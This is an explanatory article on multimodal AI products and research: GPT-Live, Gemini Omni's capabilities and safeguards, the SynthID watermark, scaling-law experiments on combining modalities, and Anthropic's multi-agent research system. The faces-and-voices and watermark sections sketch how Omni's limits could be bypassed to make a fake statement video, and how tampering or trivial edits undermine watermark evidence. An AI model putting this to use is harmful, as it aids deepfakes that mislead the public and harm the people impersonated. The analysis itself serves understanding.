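People preferred GPT-Live-1 to ChatGPT's previous voice mode 75.7% of the time, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, another article in The Batch. Agora, which sells voice infrastructure, found that the typical reply came only 205 milliseconds sooner. The clearer improvement was in handling interruptions. In 60 tests with sounds that should not have interrupted the assistant, GPT-Live reacted wrongly once and the earlier mode 22 times. Agora also found that GPT-Live may join conversations not addressed to it, which is a new problem.

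GPT-Live still uses preset voices. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), when the system passes work to another model, that model's safeguards apply, and the system checks both sides of the conversation live. Parts of OpenAI's safety software need text divided into separate turns, so a server produces a provisional transcript and revises it as more speech arrives. Finalizing a turn too early can put words in the wrong order or break up the conversation, but waiting delays the checks that need the finished turn.

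## Gemini Omni: what a product sold as anything-to-anything does

Google announced Gemini Omni on May 19, 2026. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* describes a model that "can create anything from any input — starting with video", and says image and audio output will come "in time". The first model in the family, Gemini Omni Flash, takes a mix of media and returns a short video with sound.

The cyclist could send Gemini Omni the photograph with a typed question and get back a ten-second video of hands refitting the chain while a voice explains. It could not return a drawing, and the version for developers could not take a spoken question.

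### Inputs and outputs by version

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) lists text, images, audio and video as inputs, and video with audio as the only output. From launch, the only audio Google's products accepted was a voice reference, a sample of how someone should sound. When developers got a preview on June 30, Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview* marked audio as "not supported". This evidently refers to separate audio files, since the same page gives a maximum length for video with audio.

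| Version and channel | Date (2026) | Takes | Returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First version, model card | May | text, images, audio, video | video with sound |
| First version, Gemini app, Flow and YouTube | May | text, images, video, voice references | video with sound |
| First version, Google Cloud preview | June | text, images, video | text, video with sound |
| 1.1, Google Cloud preview | August | text, images, video | text, video with sound |
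| 1.1, Gemini API | August | text, images, video | video with sound |
| 1.2, Gemini API | November | text, images, video | text, video with sound |

Other companies' programs call Google's models through the Gemini API. The API's guide to version 1.1, Google's *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash*, contradicts itself about audio. Near the top, Google writes that the model processes text, images, audio and video simultaneously. Further down, in the list of limitations, Google writes that users cannot upload audio references or edit voices, and that the model ignores any sound in a reference clip. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash*, the API's specification page for the same version, does not list audio as an input.

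Google released version 1.2 on November 5. Google's announcement, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026), lists the main changes as 15-second clips, better consistency and a 30% price cut. The inputs and outputs in the table's last row come from TrustList, a software directory whose *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* summarizes Google's documentation. Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, cuts video generation price by 30%* (2026) mentions "audio cues" among the references a user can supply, so some channels may accept more types of input than the API does.

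Mediasat also calls 1.2 the first Omni model to reach general availability, but Google's changelog for API developers lists 1.1 as reaching it in August. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* still labeled 1.1 a preview, which may explain the disagreement.

If we count combinations of inputs and outputs as before, and treat a video and its soundtrack as one output, the model card describes at most 15 × 1 = 15 combinations. Version 1.1 in the API handles 7 × 1 = 7, and version 1.2 handles 7 × 3 = 21 if TrustList is right about text output. A strict any-to-any model would handle 225. Qwen3-Omni, which isn't sold as anything-to-anything, handles 45.

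Google's restrictions account for part of this gap. According to the model card, Omni Flash can already change what people say in a video, but Google has restricted this ability while it works out how to offer it safely. The model can therefore probably do more than the specification pages list, though customers can't use everything the slogan implies.

### Separate models for the other outputs

Google uses other models for the remaining outputs. Its changelog lists Nano Banana 2.1 for images, Lyria 3.5 for music, Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS for reading text aloud and Gemini 3.8 Live for spoken conversation, all released between September 3 and October 6. A developer who wanted to give the cyclist both a drawing and a spoken answer would probably still have to link two of these models.

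Other developers' models also cover only part of the range. MiniMax H3 is the closest to Gemini Omni, with the same inputs and outputs that Omni's model card lists. Qwen3.5-Omni, HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni and GPT-5.4 return different mixes of text, audio and images, but none produces video.

### Why outsiders cannot check that it is one model

The model card's one sentence on architecture describes Omni Flash as a transformer, the standard network design for language models, with "native multimodal support" for text, vision, video and audio inputs. "Native" applies only to the inputs. The card's general description adds that the model combines "Gemini's intelligence with our generative media models". The card does not explain how the system produces video, how many networks are involved, how large they are or whether Google trained them together.

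At least three designs fit this description. Omni could be a single network that writes text and removes noise from patches of video in the same sequence, as Transfusion does with pictures. It could be a Gemini model trained together with a separate video generator, which its hidden states guide. Or Gemini could write a detailed prompt and send it, along with the user's files, to a generator that Google trained separately. In all three cases, the user would upload the same files and receive a clip.

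The API's response format includes a "thought" step before the video, which suggests that a language model works through the request first. That would happen in all three designs.

Google's token accounting is a stronger hint that the network generates video as tokens. TrustList reports that Google charges for 5,792 output tokens per second of 720p video. Ten seconds come to 57,920 tokens, exactly the output limit in Google Cloud's documentation for the first two versions. But Google could also have chosen the rate just for billing. For version 1.2 the numbers no longer match, because 15 seconds would take 86,880 tokens and TrustList gives the limit as 65,536.

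Testing the system from outside can answer only part of the question. If someone uploads a clip of an odd, irregular movement that no ordinary description would capture, and the output reproduces it closely, the generator must have received more than a written prompt. One of Google's demonstrations does something similar, transferring a whale's swimming motion to a shiny fluid. But a linked system can hand the file itself to the generator, as HuggingGPT did with a person's pose, so success would not show that there is only one network. Determining whether there is only one would require the weights, the code or a proper account of the training.

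Whether Omni is a single network or several linked models matters for safety as well as for marketing. If one part of Omni writes a prompt for another, a filter could check that prompt before any video is made, whereas a single network may produce no such text to check. Google says that it filters both the user's prompt and the finished video, which works with either design. Google also produces 1080p and 4K clips by upscaling, so the complete product has several stages even if its core is a single network.

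### Evaluations and admitted limits

Google published no test results with the May model card and promised them for the API release. *Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports two sets of results from after that release. On public leaderboards, where scores come from comparisons between models' outputs, Omni Flash was first in video generation with 1,527 points and second in video editing with 1,347, behind ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 with 1,377. These are Elo ratings. In the usual version, a model rated R_A should beat one rated R_B with probability

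P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 30 points gives Seedance a probability of about 54%, so the two are close.

The other results come from comparisons that Google ran itself, using human raters. Omni Flash came first for overall preference and for following instructions on 504 video edits and on 1,003 prompts from a public benchmark by Meta. On 355 tasks that start from an image, it tied for first with Grok-Imagine-Video and Kling. These are good results for a video model, but they all concern the first version, and none of them tests the range of inputs and outputs that the slogan promises. TrustList found no independent test of version 1.2. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026), for instance, covers the features and who can use them but doesn't include a trial of the model.

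The model card lists three weaknesses: consistency across a series of edits, complex motion, and perfectly accurate text. The API guide, however, says text will be "correct and readable". It also warns that long editing prompts can cause unintended changes, and recommends adding "Keep everything else the same". Mediasat reports that Google still acknowledges trouble with fast sports, rapid script changes, and complex physics in version 1.2.

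Consistency may be hard partly because of how version 1.1 extends videos. It adds up to ten seconds at a time, to a maximum of 40, and uses the last ten seconds as context. Earlier versions used only the final second, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash With Greater Video Creation Controls* (2026). Suppose the cyclist's red glove appears in the first ten seconds and then leaves the picture. The model generates seconds 20 to 30 using only seconds 10 to 20 as context, so if the glove has to return, the model may give it a different color. Google recommends supplying reference images with each extension, which would solve this problem.

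### Faces and voices

Omni lets users create avatars, which are digital versions of themselves, and generate videos that look and sound like them. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* said in its headline that Google had held back the avatar mode, but Google's own post says that avatars are available from the start and that speech editing is held back. The feature's safety depends largely on checking that the face and voice belong to the person creating the avatar, and the post does not explain how Google does this.

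Unlike an avatar, which generates a new scene, speech editing would change only the words in a real recording, leaving the room, clothes and gestures as they were. Such a fake could be very convincing because nearly everything in it is genuine. In the API for version 1.1, Google blocks voice editing. It also blocks the workaround of uploading a video of someone talking and asking for an extension with more dialogue. Users can add dialogue only to clips that Omni generated.

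The API also rejects uploaded images of "certain recognizable people". Users who live in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom also cannot upload images of minors, or edit or extend uploaded videos. The guide does not list these regional limits for other countries.

These rules leave gaps. A filter for recognizable people presumably protects politicians and celebrities better than a colleague or a former partner. Google DeepMind also advertises on its product page that users can supply a picture of a character with their own video, and the character will match their "motion and dialogue". This is the reverse of the edit Google restricts, since it keeps the words and changes the face. Someone could record a statement and try to make another person appear to deliver it.

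The voice would still be wrong, but a separate model could fix that. Google's own speech models can replicate a voice, but this requires "consent verification", according to the changelog. Someone could instead clone the voice with another company's software that lacks such a check, then replace the soundtrack. Restricting speech in Omni makes such fakes harder to produce but cannot prevent them, because people can link Omni to other tools. According to Mediasat, anyone with a Google account can make 15-second clips with version 1.2 in Google Vids, and the new version has more natural dialogue and tighter lip-sync.

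### What a watermark can establish

Google puts an invisible watermark called SynthID in every video that Omni makes. A simple textbook watermark illustrates the principle, although SynthID's own method may be quite different. Take a frame with n pixels and a secret pattern w, in which each wᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. The generator adds awᵢ to the brightness of each pixel, where a is small. The detector knows the pattern and calculates

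c = (1/n) Σ xᵢwᵢ,

where xᵢ is the pixel's brightness relative to the frame's average. Without the watermark, the positive and negative terms nearly cancel out. With it, c rises by a.

A 720p frame has 1,280 × 720 = 921,600 pixels. If brightness typically varies by 50 levels out of 256, then c for an unmarked frame has a standard deviation of 50/√921,600 ≈ 0.052. Changing each pixel by one level, which nobody would notice, raises c by 1, or 19 standard deviations. A rise that large would almost never happen by chance. But if compression or deliberate tampering destroys 90% of the pattern, c rises by only 0.1, or about two standard deviations, and a detector strict enough to avoid false alarms would miss the pattern in that frame. Combining many frames helps, though a determined person can also damage more of the pattern.

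A clear detection is therefore strong evidence that a video passed through one of Google's systems, but weak evidence that the events shown did not happen. Omni marks videos that it edits as well as those it generates, and the watermark alone does not show what changed. If Omni improved the lighting in a genuine recording of an accident, the recording would carry the same watermark as an invented accident. Someone who wanted to discredit real footage could even make a trivial edit with Omni and then point to the watermark.

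A missing watermark is much weaker evidence. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 clips are synthetic, 30 of those come from Google, and the detector finds 27 of the 30 with no false alarms. Of the 973 clips without a detected mark, 73 are synthetic, so the probability that such a clip is synthetic falls only from 10% to 7.5%. The result would be similar whenever most synthetic video comes from other companies' generators. The real detection rate for Omni's videos is hard to judge because the model card gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate.

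Videos from the Gemini app, Flow and YouTube also carry C2PA Content Credentials, a signed record of a file's origin. This record can hold details that a simple watermark can't, such as which program edited the file. But it is stored as data attached to the video, so it can disappear when someone records the screen or a website re-encodes the clip. The watermark is more likely to survive because it is in the picture itself.

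Google said in its May launch post that viewers could verify Omni videos in the Gemini app, Chrome and Search. In November, the product page still listed verification in Chrome and Search as "coming soon".

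## Experiments on whether joining modalities makes a model more capable

A model that handles more kinds of data can do more tasks, but it may not do any of them better. Joining modalities could improve a model in three ways, and researchers have tested each separately. Training on one modality might improve performance in another, learning to generate images might help a model understand them, and a single network might outperform linked specialist models on the same task.

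### Synergy and competition

Much of the evidence about training comes from scaling laws, which are equations that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. A lower loss means better predictions. For a single modality, the usual equation is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. Researchers find the other constants by fitting the equation to many training runs.

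Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, extended this equation to pairs of modalities. They compared one model trained on two modalities with two separate models, each trained on the same number of tokens of its own modality. They called it competition if the joint model did worse and synergy if it did better. Their equation for the joint model's loss starts from the average loss of the separate models, subtracts a constant C for synergy, and adds two terms for competition. One competition term shrinks as the model grows, and the other as the dataset grows. Synergy and competition cancel out at what they call the competition barrier.

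As an example with invented numbers, suppose synergy lowers the loss by 0.05, while competition for weights raises it by 0.15 in a model with 1 billion weights, and this increase is inversely proportional to the square root of the model's size. If we ignore the data term, the two effects are equal at 9 billion weights, because 0.15/√9 = 0.05. The joint model does better than separate models only above that size.

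This approach lets a builder estimate how large a model must be before joining two modalities helps. But Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, point out that the barrier exists because the equation treats synergy as a constant. The competition terms shrink toward zero with scale, so any pair of modalities with a positive C must eventually cross the barrier. The prediction that scale turns competition into synergy therefore comes partly from the choice of equation.

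*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) uses a more flexible equation for text, images and audio. It replaces N with the number of weights effectively available to a modality when others share the model. It also replaces D with an effective number of tokens, which counts repeated data less than new data and adds or subtracts an amount for the effect of training on the other modalities. In this equation, a second modality can provide useful data for the first while also taking up weights that the first could have used.

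### With or without a separate image encoder

Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models to compare early fusion and late fusion, two architectures that differ in where text and images meet in the network. The early-fusion models pass image patches through one linear layer and straight into the main network. The late-fusion models first process the image in a separate encoder, as LLaVA does. Unlike LLaVA, both kinds learn everything from scratch on text and images together. They accept images but produce only text.

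Early-fusion and late-fusion models performed about equally well for the same amount of compute. In both, ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11%, close to the rate for text-only models. Early fusion did slightly better at small sizes, but the gap closed as the models grew. After further training on instructions, early-fusion models with 1.5 billion weights averaged 47.6% on five image question-answering tests, compared with 46.8% for late fusion.

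So a separate image encoder has no built-in advantage, at least in models trained from scratch at these sizes. But the experiment only compares two ways of joining text and images, which can't show whether joining them makes a model better than keeping them separate.

Shukor and colleagues also compared training models from scratch with starting from a language model already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens of text. On captions, the models trained from scratch caught up after fewer than 100 billion tokens, but they might need up to 1 trillion on plain text and on documents that mix text with pictures. Earlier training on text therefore seems to help much less with captioning than with text itself.

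Some evidence also supports partial sharing. In one set of models, each layer had eight alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and the network learned which expert should process each token. These models did better than models with one fixed expert for text and another for images. The learned experts specialized in text or images mostly in the first and last layers, while those in the middle layers more often processed both.

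### What a token of text is worth

Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, measured how much different kinds of data help each other. Early and late fusion again refer to when training first includes images. The models have 189 million to 3.5 billion weights and use an existing image encoder. They can read images but not generate them, so the results don't cover learning to generate images.

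Liew and colleagues used two kinds of data with images. Interleaved documents are web pages in which pictures appear among the text, and captioned images come with a short description. Their equation for the loss is

L = L₀ + A × D_base^(−α) ± B × ρ × Φ.

The first two terms describe ordinary learning, and the last describes competition. The factor ρ depends on the share of tokens from data with images, and Φ grows from 0 toward 1 as training on the mixture continues. The competition term is positive for the loss on text and negative for the loss on data with images, so a larger share of images makes the model worse at text and better at captions.

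D_base is the amount of training data, but it counts tokens from other kinds of data at an exchange rate:

| To reduce the loss on | One token of | Is worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interleaved documents | plain text | 1.34 interleaved tokens |
| Captions | plain text | 0.013 caption tokens |
| Plain text | interleaved documents | 0.765 text tokens |
| Plain text | captioned images | 0.438 text tokens |

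Suppose a model trains on 10 billion tokens of text and then on 10 billion tokens of captioned images. The text helps with captioning only as much as another 0.13 billion caption tokens would, so it takes about 77 text tokens to replace one caption token. If the second dataset consists of interleaved documents instead, the text helps as much as another 13.4 billion tokens of those documents would.

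Much of the benefit behind the rate of 1.34 is probably text helping with text rather than strong transfer between modalities, because interleaved documents closely resemble ordinary web pages and the models predict only words. A caption depends on what is in the picture, which text alone can't show, and including pictures in the data isn't enough either. When Liew and colleagues trained on all three kinds of data, an interleaved token was worth only about 0.18 caption tokens for captioning, presumably because the text around a picture on a web page often doesn't describe it.

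In the other direction, captioned images do teach the model something about text, but less than half as much per token as text does. Competition then adds a further cost. If R is the share of caption tokens in the mixture, the factor for the text loss is

ρ = kR / (kR + 1 − R), with k = 0.105.

When half the tokens come from captioned images, ρ is 0.095. Multiplying this by the fitted B of 0.741 gives an increase in text loss of up to 0.07. When four-fifths of the tokens come from captioned images, the increase is up to 0.22. The formula no longer holds close to R = 1, where the model's ability with text collapses.

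### When to add the images

Liew and colleagues then gave every model the same 56 billion tokens of text and captions and changed only the order. The base term adds up the tokens at their exchange rates, so the order affects only the competition term. If the model trains on text alone first, the captions are more concentrated in the second stage, which helps captioning and hurts text.

| Model | Schedule | Caption loss | Text loss |
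| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 million weights | 45% captions throughout | 1.149 | 3.410 |
| 300 million weights | text, then 78% captions | 1.049 | 3.534 |
| 300 million weights | text, then captions only | 0.990 | 6.314 |
| 1 billion weights | 45% captions throughout | 0.966 | 3.026 |
| 1 billion weights | text, then 78% captions | 0.903 | 3.159 |
| 1 billion weights | text, then captions only | 0.871 | 5.854 |

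The advantage of the latest schedule for captions fell from 0.159 in the smaller model to 0.095 in the larger one. Across all their model sizes, Liew and colleagues found that this advantage shrinks in proportion to N^(−0.5), where N is the number of weights, so a model ten times larger would keep about a third of it. The two models in the table have 272 million and 1,118 million weights, for which the rule predicts a drop to 0.078, somewhat larger than the measured drop. The harm to text did not shrink noticeably with size.

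Lower caption loss also did not produce better answers about images. For the larger model, accuracy on MME, an image test, was 70.6% with early fusion and 68.4% with the latest schedule. On GQA, another image test, the figures were 41.3% and 42.1%. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a text test, fell from 48.6% to 31.4%. Liew and colleagues conclude that early fusion works better, especially for large models.

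Training on captions alone in the second stage is an extreme case that Liew and colleagues call undesirable in practice, so the schedule with 78% captions is a fairer comparison. Under that schedule, the larger model scored 70.9% on MME, 41.6% on GQA and 45.7% on HellaSwag, so early fusion kept an advantage on text and had no clear disadvantage on images. Liew and colleagues warn that their constants may not transfer to other data or tokenizers, and today's leading models are probably far larger than any they trained.

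### What only paired data can teach

Shukor and Liew's experiments varied how much of each kind of data a model received. Ma and Narayanan instead kept the total fixed and varied how much of it was paired, meaning that both modalities describe the same thing. They divide the information that two inputs X₁ and X₂ carry about an answer Y into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

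Redundant information is present in both inputs, while synergistic information appears only when they are combined. For example, when a cyclist is trying to find the cause of a click, the sound and a video of the turning pedals may each fit several causes. Together, they may provide synergistic information that identifies the cause, such as the click always coming when the left pedal is at the top.

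In Ma and Narayanan's simplest experiment, a small network receives a picture of four handwritten digits and a recording of four spoken ones, and must output four digits. It can copy the first from the picture, the second from the recording, and the third from either, because the third digit is the same in both. The fourth output is the last digit of the sum of the two inputs' fourth digits. Knowing only one of those two digits gives no information about the correct output, because all ten possibilities remain equally likely.

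Extra unpaired pictures and recordings helped the network with the first three digits but never with the fourth. Paired examples helped with the fourth only after the network had about 2,900 different pairs and about 40,000 exposures to pairs, counting repeats. If it trained on each pair 10 times, it would need about 4,000 pairs. With 20 repeats, it would still need about 2,900, even though 2,000 would provide enough exposures.

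The order of the training data also mattered. The network learned the fourth digit and then forgot it when the paired data came before the unpaired data. When the pairs came last, the loss on that digit fell by only 0.15, compared with 0.60 when Ma and Narayanan mixed the two kinds of data throughout. These results give some support to early fusion.

The same pattern appeared with real photographs. In NLVR2, a model judges whether a sentence about two photographs is true. It needs both the sentence and the photographs to do this, and extra unpaired data did not help. In VQAv2, where a model answers questions about pictures, the question alone reveals a lot about the likely answer, and adding 124,000 questions without pictures lowered the loss by 1.20 once the model had 4,000 pairs.

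These were small classifiers, the largest with 210 million weights, and the thresholds may be quite different for large generative models. But the experiments show why two studies can get different results when they test whether adding a modality helps, since the effect depends on how much of the task requires combining the modalities and how many examples include them together.

### Does learning to draw improve understanding?

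People often argue that a model that can draw a scene must understand it better. *UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,000 questions about images, choosing types of question where drawing might help, including geometry problems, mazes, puzzles, charts and optical illusions. Wen and colleagues tested 35 models, 21 of them unified, and compared each unified model with a base model that only interprets images. Where possible, they used the base model from which the unified one was built, and otherwise the closest available substitute.

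Wen and colleagues report direct answers, without any drawing, for 17 of the unified models. Of these, 13 scored below their base models. The table gives some examples, with scores as percentages:

| Unified model | Score | Base model | Score | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MammothModa2 | 30.0 | Qwen3-VL-8B | 37.8 | −7.8 |
| OmniGen2 | 32.0 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.5 | −2.5 |
| UAE | 30.9 | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 32.4 | −1.5 |
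| BAGEL | 35.8 | LLaVA-OneVision | 33.4 | +2.5 |
| MMaDA | 21.1 | LLaDA-Instruct | 17.1 | +4.0 |

The four exceptions were BAGEL, MMaDA, Janus-Pro and AIA. None of them began as a model that only interprets images, so they had no exact base model for comparison. BAGEL, for example, began as a text model, and Wen and colleagues compared it with LLaVA-OneVision, which has a different origin. All five models that had an exact base model scored below their base models.

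Some of the scores may be unreliable. MammothModa2 scored 0 on geometry, where its base model scored 39, which looks more like a failure to answer in the expected format than a complete loss of ability. Two unrelated models, JavisGPT and TokenFlow-XL, have identical scores in all seven categories, probably because of a copying mistake. Neither problem changes the overall pattern.

The cause is less certain. Wen and colleagues argue that learning to generate interferes with learning to interpret. They doubt that the models simply forgot what they knew, because the models' developers also trained them on large amounts of data for interpreting images. But that data may have been worse than the data used to train the base models. Testing these explanations would require training the same model on the same data with and without generation.

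Unified models did better on some spatial tasks and illusions. On five such subtasks, the unified models BAGEL and Show-o2 averaged 20.6% and 22.4%, compared with 17.4% for LLaVA-OneVision. Wen and colleagues suggest that learning to produce images improves a model's understanding of shape and space. This is plausible, but choosing 5 of 30 subtasks makes it easier to find gains that arose by chance.

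### Drawing before answering

Wen and colleagues also had models draw a picture and then use it to answer. This usually lowered the score. Ovis-U1 fell from 32.2% to 24.2% and Show-o2 from 31.6% to 26.6%, while BAGEL rose from 35.8% to 36.1%.

BAGEL made large gains on puzzles that take many steps, which its average doesn't show. Its accuracy rose from 2.1% to 28.1% on mazes and from 0.9% to 19.5% on sliding puzzles. A drawing can record the position after each move, so the model doesn't have to keep track of it internally. But Ovis-U1's accuracy on sliding puzzles fell from 33.4% to 0.7%. An early error can carry over into every later step, as in a pipeline.

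The drawings were often poor. GPT-4o rated how well they showed what the model needed, on a scale from 1 to 5, and BAGEL's drawings averaged 2.86. A system linking GPT-4o to a separate image generator made better drawings, averaging 3.73, but its accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 39.0% for GPT-4o answering directly. The linked system outperformed GPT-4o alone only on puzzles and, slightly, on charts.

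### The same model with and without generation

Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026) ran the more controlled experiment in *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*. They started from a text model with 1.7 billion weights and trained versions of it to interpret images, generate them, or do both. Their models read and produce pixels directly, without a pretrained image encoder or tokenizer, so any visual ability has to come from this training. The models trained on both tasks saw as much data for each task as the single-task models did, so they trained on more data in total.

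They tried three ways of sharing weights. Each "separately" row in the table combines the scores of two models, one for each task. The first two scores measure how well models interpret images. The last two measure how well the generated images match the prompt (GenEval2) and how much people are expected to like them (HPSv3).

| Weights | Trained | Text in images | Visual detail and space | GenEval2 | HPSv3 |
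| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All shared | separately | 72.0 | 60.7 | 51.2 | 7.05 |
| All shared | jointly | 72.1 | 61.8 | 51.0 | 5.92 |
| Separate for all images | separately | 66.8 | 59.5 | 57.6 | 7.72 |
| Separate for all images | jointly | 62.1 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 7.97 |
| Separate for generated images only | jointly | 72.1 | 62.4 | 64.0 | 7.90 |

When all weights were shared, learning to generate images slightly improved image interpretation, but the generated images became less appealing. With separate weights for all images, generation improved and interpretation got worse. The last design avoided both losses. It uses the same weights for text and input images, and separate weights for generated images, much as BAGEL does.

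This suggests that joining the two abilities need not cause the losses that Wen and colleagues found. However, the last design differs from the others in more than its weights. Wu and colleagues also devoted 20% of its training mixture to reconstructing partly hidden images, which may account for some of its success.

### Gains from shared knowledge

Wu and colleagues then used the last design to test whether generation helps more when both tasks need the same knowledge. For geometry, they trained one model only to solve problems and another to solve problems and draw diagrams. They trained a third model on the same diagrams, but to describe them in words instead of drawing them. Comparing the second and third models shows whether drawing itself helps, or just the additional geometry data.

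| Test | Problems only | Plus describing diagrams | Plus drawing diagrams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geometry3K | 59.9 | 63.6 | 65.4 |
| PGPS9K | 72.4 | 73.9 | 73.4 |
| MathVerse | 60.1 | 59.1 | 63.2 |
| MathVista | 71.8 | 73.6 | 74.3 |

Drawing improved all four scores, by an average of 3.0 points. Describing the same diagrams improved them by an average of 1.5, so about half the gain came from the extra data and half from drawing. On PGPS9K, describing the diagrams worked slightly better than drawing them.

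In Wen and colleagues' tests, by contrast, geometry was one of the unified models' weaker areas. OmniGen2 scored 14% on it, compared with 23% for its base model. The difference is probably due to the training data, because learning to draw geometric diagrams requires a model to get angles and intersections exactly right, unlike learning to generate ordinary photographs and illustrations.

Joint training improved both kinds of task in two other areas. Wu and colleagues trained a model to convert icons into SVG, a code that describes shapes, and to draw icons from that code. It scored 81.7 out of 100 for writing the code, against 80.6 for a model trained only on that task, and 86.5 for drawing, against 80.2. For three-dimensional space, they combined questions about distance, depth and camera movement with tasks such as drawing a room after the camera has moved. The average score on nine tests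 of spatial understanding rose from 57.2 to 59.0, with gains on eight of them, and the generated views became more accurate.

According to Wu and colleagues, other recent studies also found that interpreting and generating can improve each other, but mainly on carefully designed tasks. Their own results are limited in the same way, because they chose geometry, icons and space, where both abilities seemed likely to need the same knowledge. They did not run a matching experiment on tasks where the two share little knowledge, which would have been the best check on their explanation.

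### One network against a pipeline

The last experiment in the same paper compares a single network with a linked system at editing an image when the request doesn't say exactly what to change. If the cyclist sends the photograph and asks for a picture of the bicycle ready to ride, either one has to work out that the chain belongs on the sprockets before it can change the picture.

Wu and colleagues trained three models from the same starting point and the same editing examples:

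- The single network reads the picture and the request, reasons about the change, writes an explicit instruction and generates the edited picture.
- The planner reads the picture and the request, and writes only the explicit instruction.
- The executor reads the picture, the request and the explicit instruction, and generates the edited picture.

The pipeline consists of the planner and the executor. The executor receives the original picture, unlike the prompt-only tools that Patel and colleagues tested, so the instruction doesn't have to describe everything that should stay the same. Half of each model's training data consisted of the same general-purpose examples.

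| Test | Pipeline | Single network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RISEBench, changes over time | 18.8 | 22.4 |
| RISEBench, cause and effect | 22.2 | 27.8 |
| RISEBench, space | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| RISEBench, logic | 11.8 | 9.4 |
| **RISEBench, overall** | **16.7** | **18.9** |
| KRIS-Bench, factual | 61.4 | 64.7 |
| KRIS-Bench, conceptual | 71.2 | 72.3 |
| KRIS-Bench, procedural | 64.6 | 66.2 |
| **KRIS-Bench, overall** | **66.5** | **68.3** |

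The single network did better overall on both tests, but by only about 2 points. The RISEBench percentages are consistent with the single network completing 68 of 360 tasks and the pipeline completing 60. If the two systems were equally good and their results independent, a gap at least this large would occur by chance more than 40% of the time. Both systems attempted the same tasks, so their results are probably correlated, which makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation than that figure suggests. The consistent lead on KRIS-Bench is also evidence for the single network. However, Wu and colleagues give no margins of error, and the pipeline did better on logic, where one might expect a separate planning step to help most.

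The experiment doesn't show why the single network did better. The single network's reasoning stays in the sequence while it generates the picture, whereas the pipeline's executor receives only the planner's final instruction. A pipeline that also passed on the planner's reasoning might close part of the gap without joint training. The pipeline also could not check the edited picture and try again.

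Using the same starting model for both systems makes the comparison fair, but it removes the main practical advantage of a pipeline, choosing the best available model for each step. The planner here had to be a small model that could also generate images. A much stronger planner that only interprets images could easily outweigh a 2-point disadvantage.

Wen and colleagues' results allow a rougher comparison. When they linked a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model to a separate image editor and had it draw before answering, it scored 33.0%. Six unified models that they paired with Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored between 28.8% and 34.3% in the same setting, and the linked system matched or beat five of them. For speech, Billa's pipelines likewise matched or beat most of the models that process sound directly.

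### What to expect as models add modalities

These experiments support the limited claim that adding a modality can improve a model's existing abilities when the new task requires knowledge that the old ones also use and the training data connects them. Whether video generation improves a model's reasoning may therefore depend on the kind of reasoning. Learning to generate video might help a model predict where a falling object will land, but these experiments provide no evidence that it would help with a legal argument.

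The main uncertainty is how model size affects these results. Aghajanyan and colleagues' equation implies that competition between modalities fades as models grow, but Liew and colleagues found that its harm to text performance stayed almost constant up to 3.5 billion weights. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of image generation only in a small model. A company with a much larger model could repeat their comparison by training it on the same data with and without image generation, but the work described here includes no such test from the developers of the largest models.

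## Anthropic's research system: several agents on one task

A linked system can also consist of several similar language models that all work with text. Linking them lets them work at the same time, each with its own context, but adds no new modality.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system that answers research questions by having several agents search the web and a user's documents. A lead agent first makes a plan and saves it outside its context, because the system cuts off context beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts subagents, typically three to five at once, and gives each a part of the question. Each subagent searches, evaluates the results, refines its next search and returns its findings. The lead agent merges these findings and decides whether to start more subagents. When it has enough information, another agent adds citations to the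 report.

Suppose five subagents each read 100,000 tokens of web pages and return a 1,000-token summary. The lead agent then reads 5,000 tokens instead of 500,000, which would not fit in its context. But it never receives the pages, so it can't use details that the summaries leave out, just as a model given only a caption can't recover the rest of the picture.

The system's performance depends heavily on how the lead agent divides the work. In an early version, the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. Early versions also started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. Anthropic now has the lead agent give each subagent a goal, an output format, guidance on tools and clear limits, and has added rules on team size, from one agent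 for a simple fact to more than ten for complex research.

### The gain and what it cost

In Anthropic's internal evaluation, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found them by dividing up the search, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

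Outsiders can't check this result, because Anthropic published neither the questions nor the scores. A 90.2% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%. Anthropic says that teams do especially well on questions with several independent directions, so the gain depends on how many such questions the evaluation contained.

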